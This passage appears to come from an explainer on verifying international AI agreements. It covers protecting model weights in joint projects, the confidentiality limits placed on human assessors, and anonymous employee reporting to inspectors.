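Divided keys protect stored weights and backups better than weights in use. The chips need the weights in readable form to answer a question, so the members must unlock them inside the machine. The members then depend on confidential computing and the guards to stop anyone copying the readable version. A host would have its best chance of copying the weights if it seized the building while the model was running, so the members would want to be able to wipe the memory quickly.

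### What the staff take home

These barriers do little to protect know-how. Leaking a terabyte through a narrow connection may take months, but an engineer can describe a better training method in a few sentences.

Harack and colleagues point out that a human assessor's memory, unlike a computer's, can't be wiped. They consider using assessors only when automatic tests give an unclear answer, and letting each one report only a single yes or no. The assessor could raise a flag that both sides can see from outside the building, which would avoid any electronic connection. Afterwards, assessors might have to agree not to work for any government or leading AI company for some years. In the most extreme version, they would live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most cases.

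A few assessors might accept such conditions for a while, but the hundreds of engineers that a large AI project usually needs probably wouldn't. A joint project would have to compete for them with companies that pay well and let them go home.

The same engineers could be witnesses. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office run by the inspectors. If everyone goes and stays for the same length of time, managers can't tell who reported something. They consider this relatively simple and ready to use, but say it is unclear how well it would work against a small group of loyal accomplices. AI may also take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people to notice anything.
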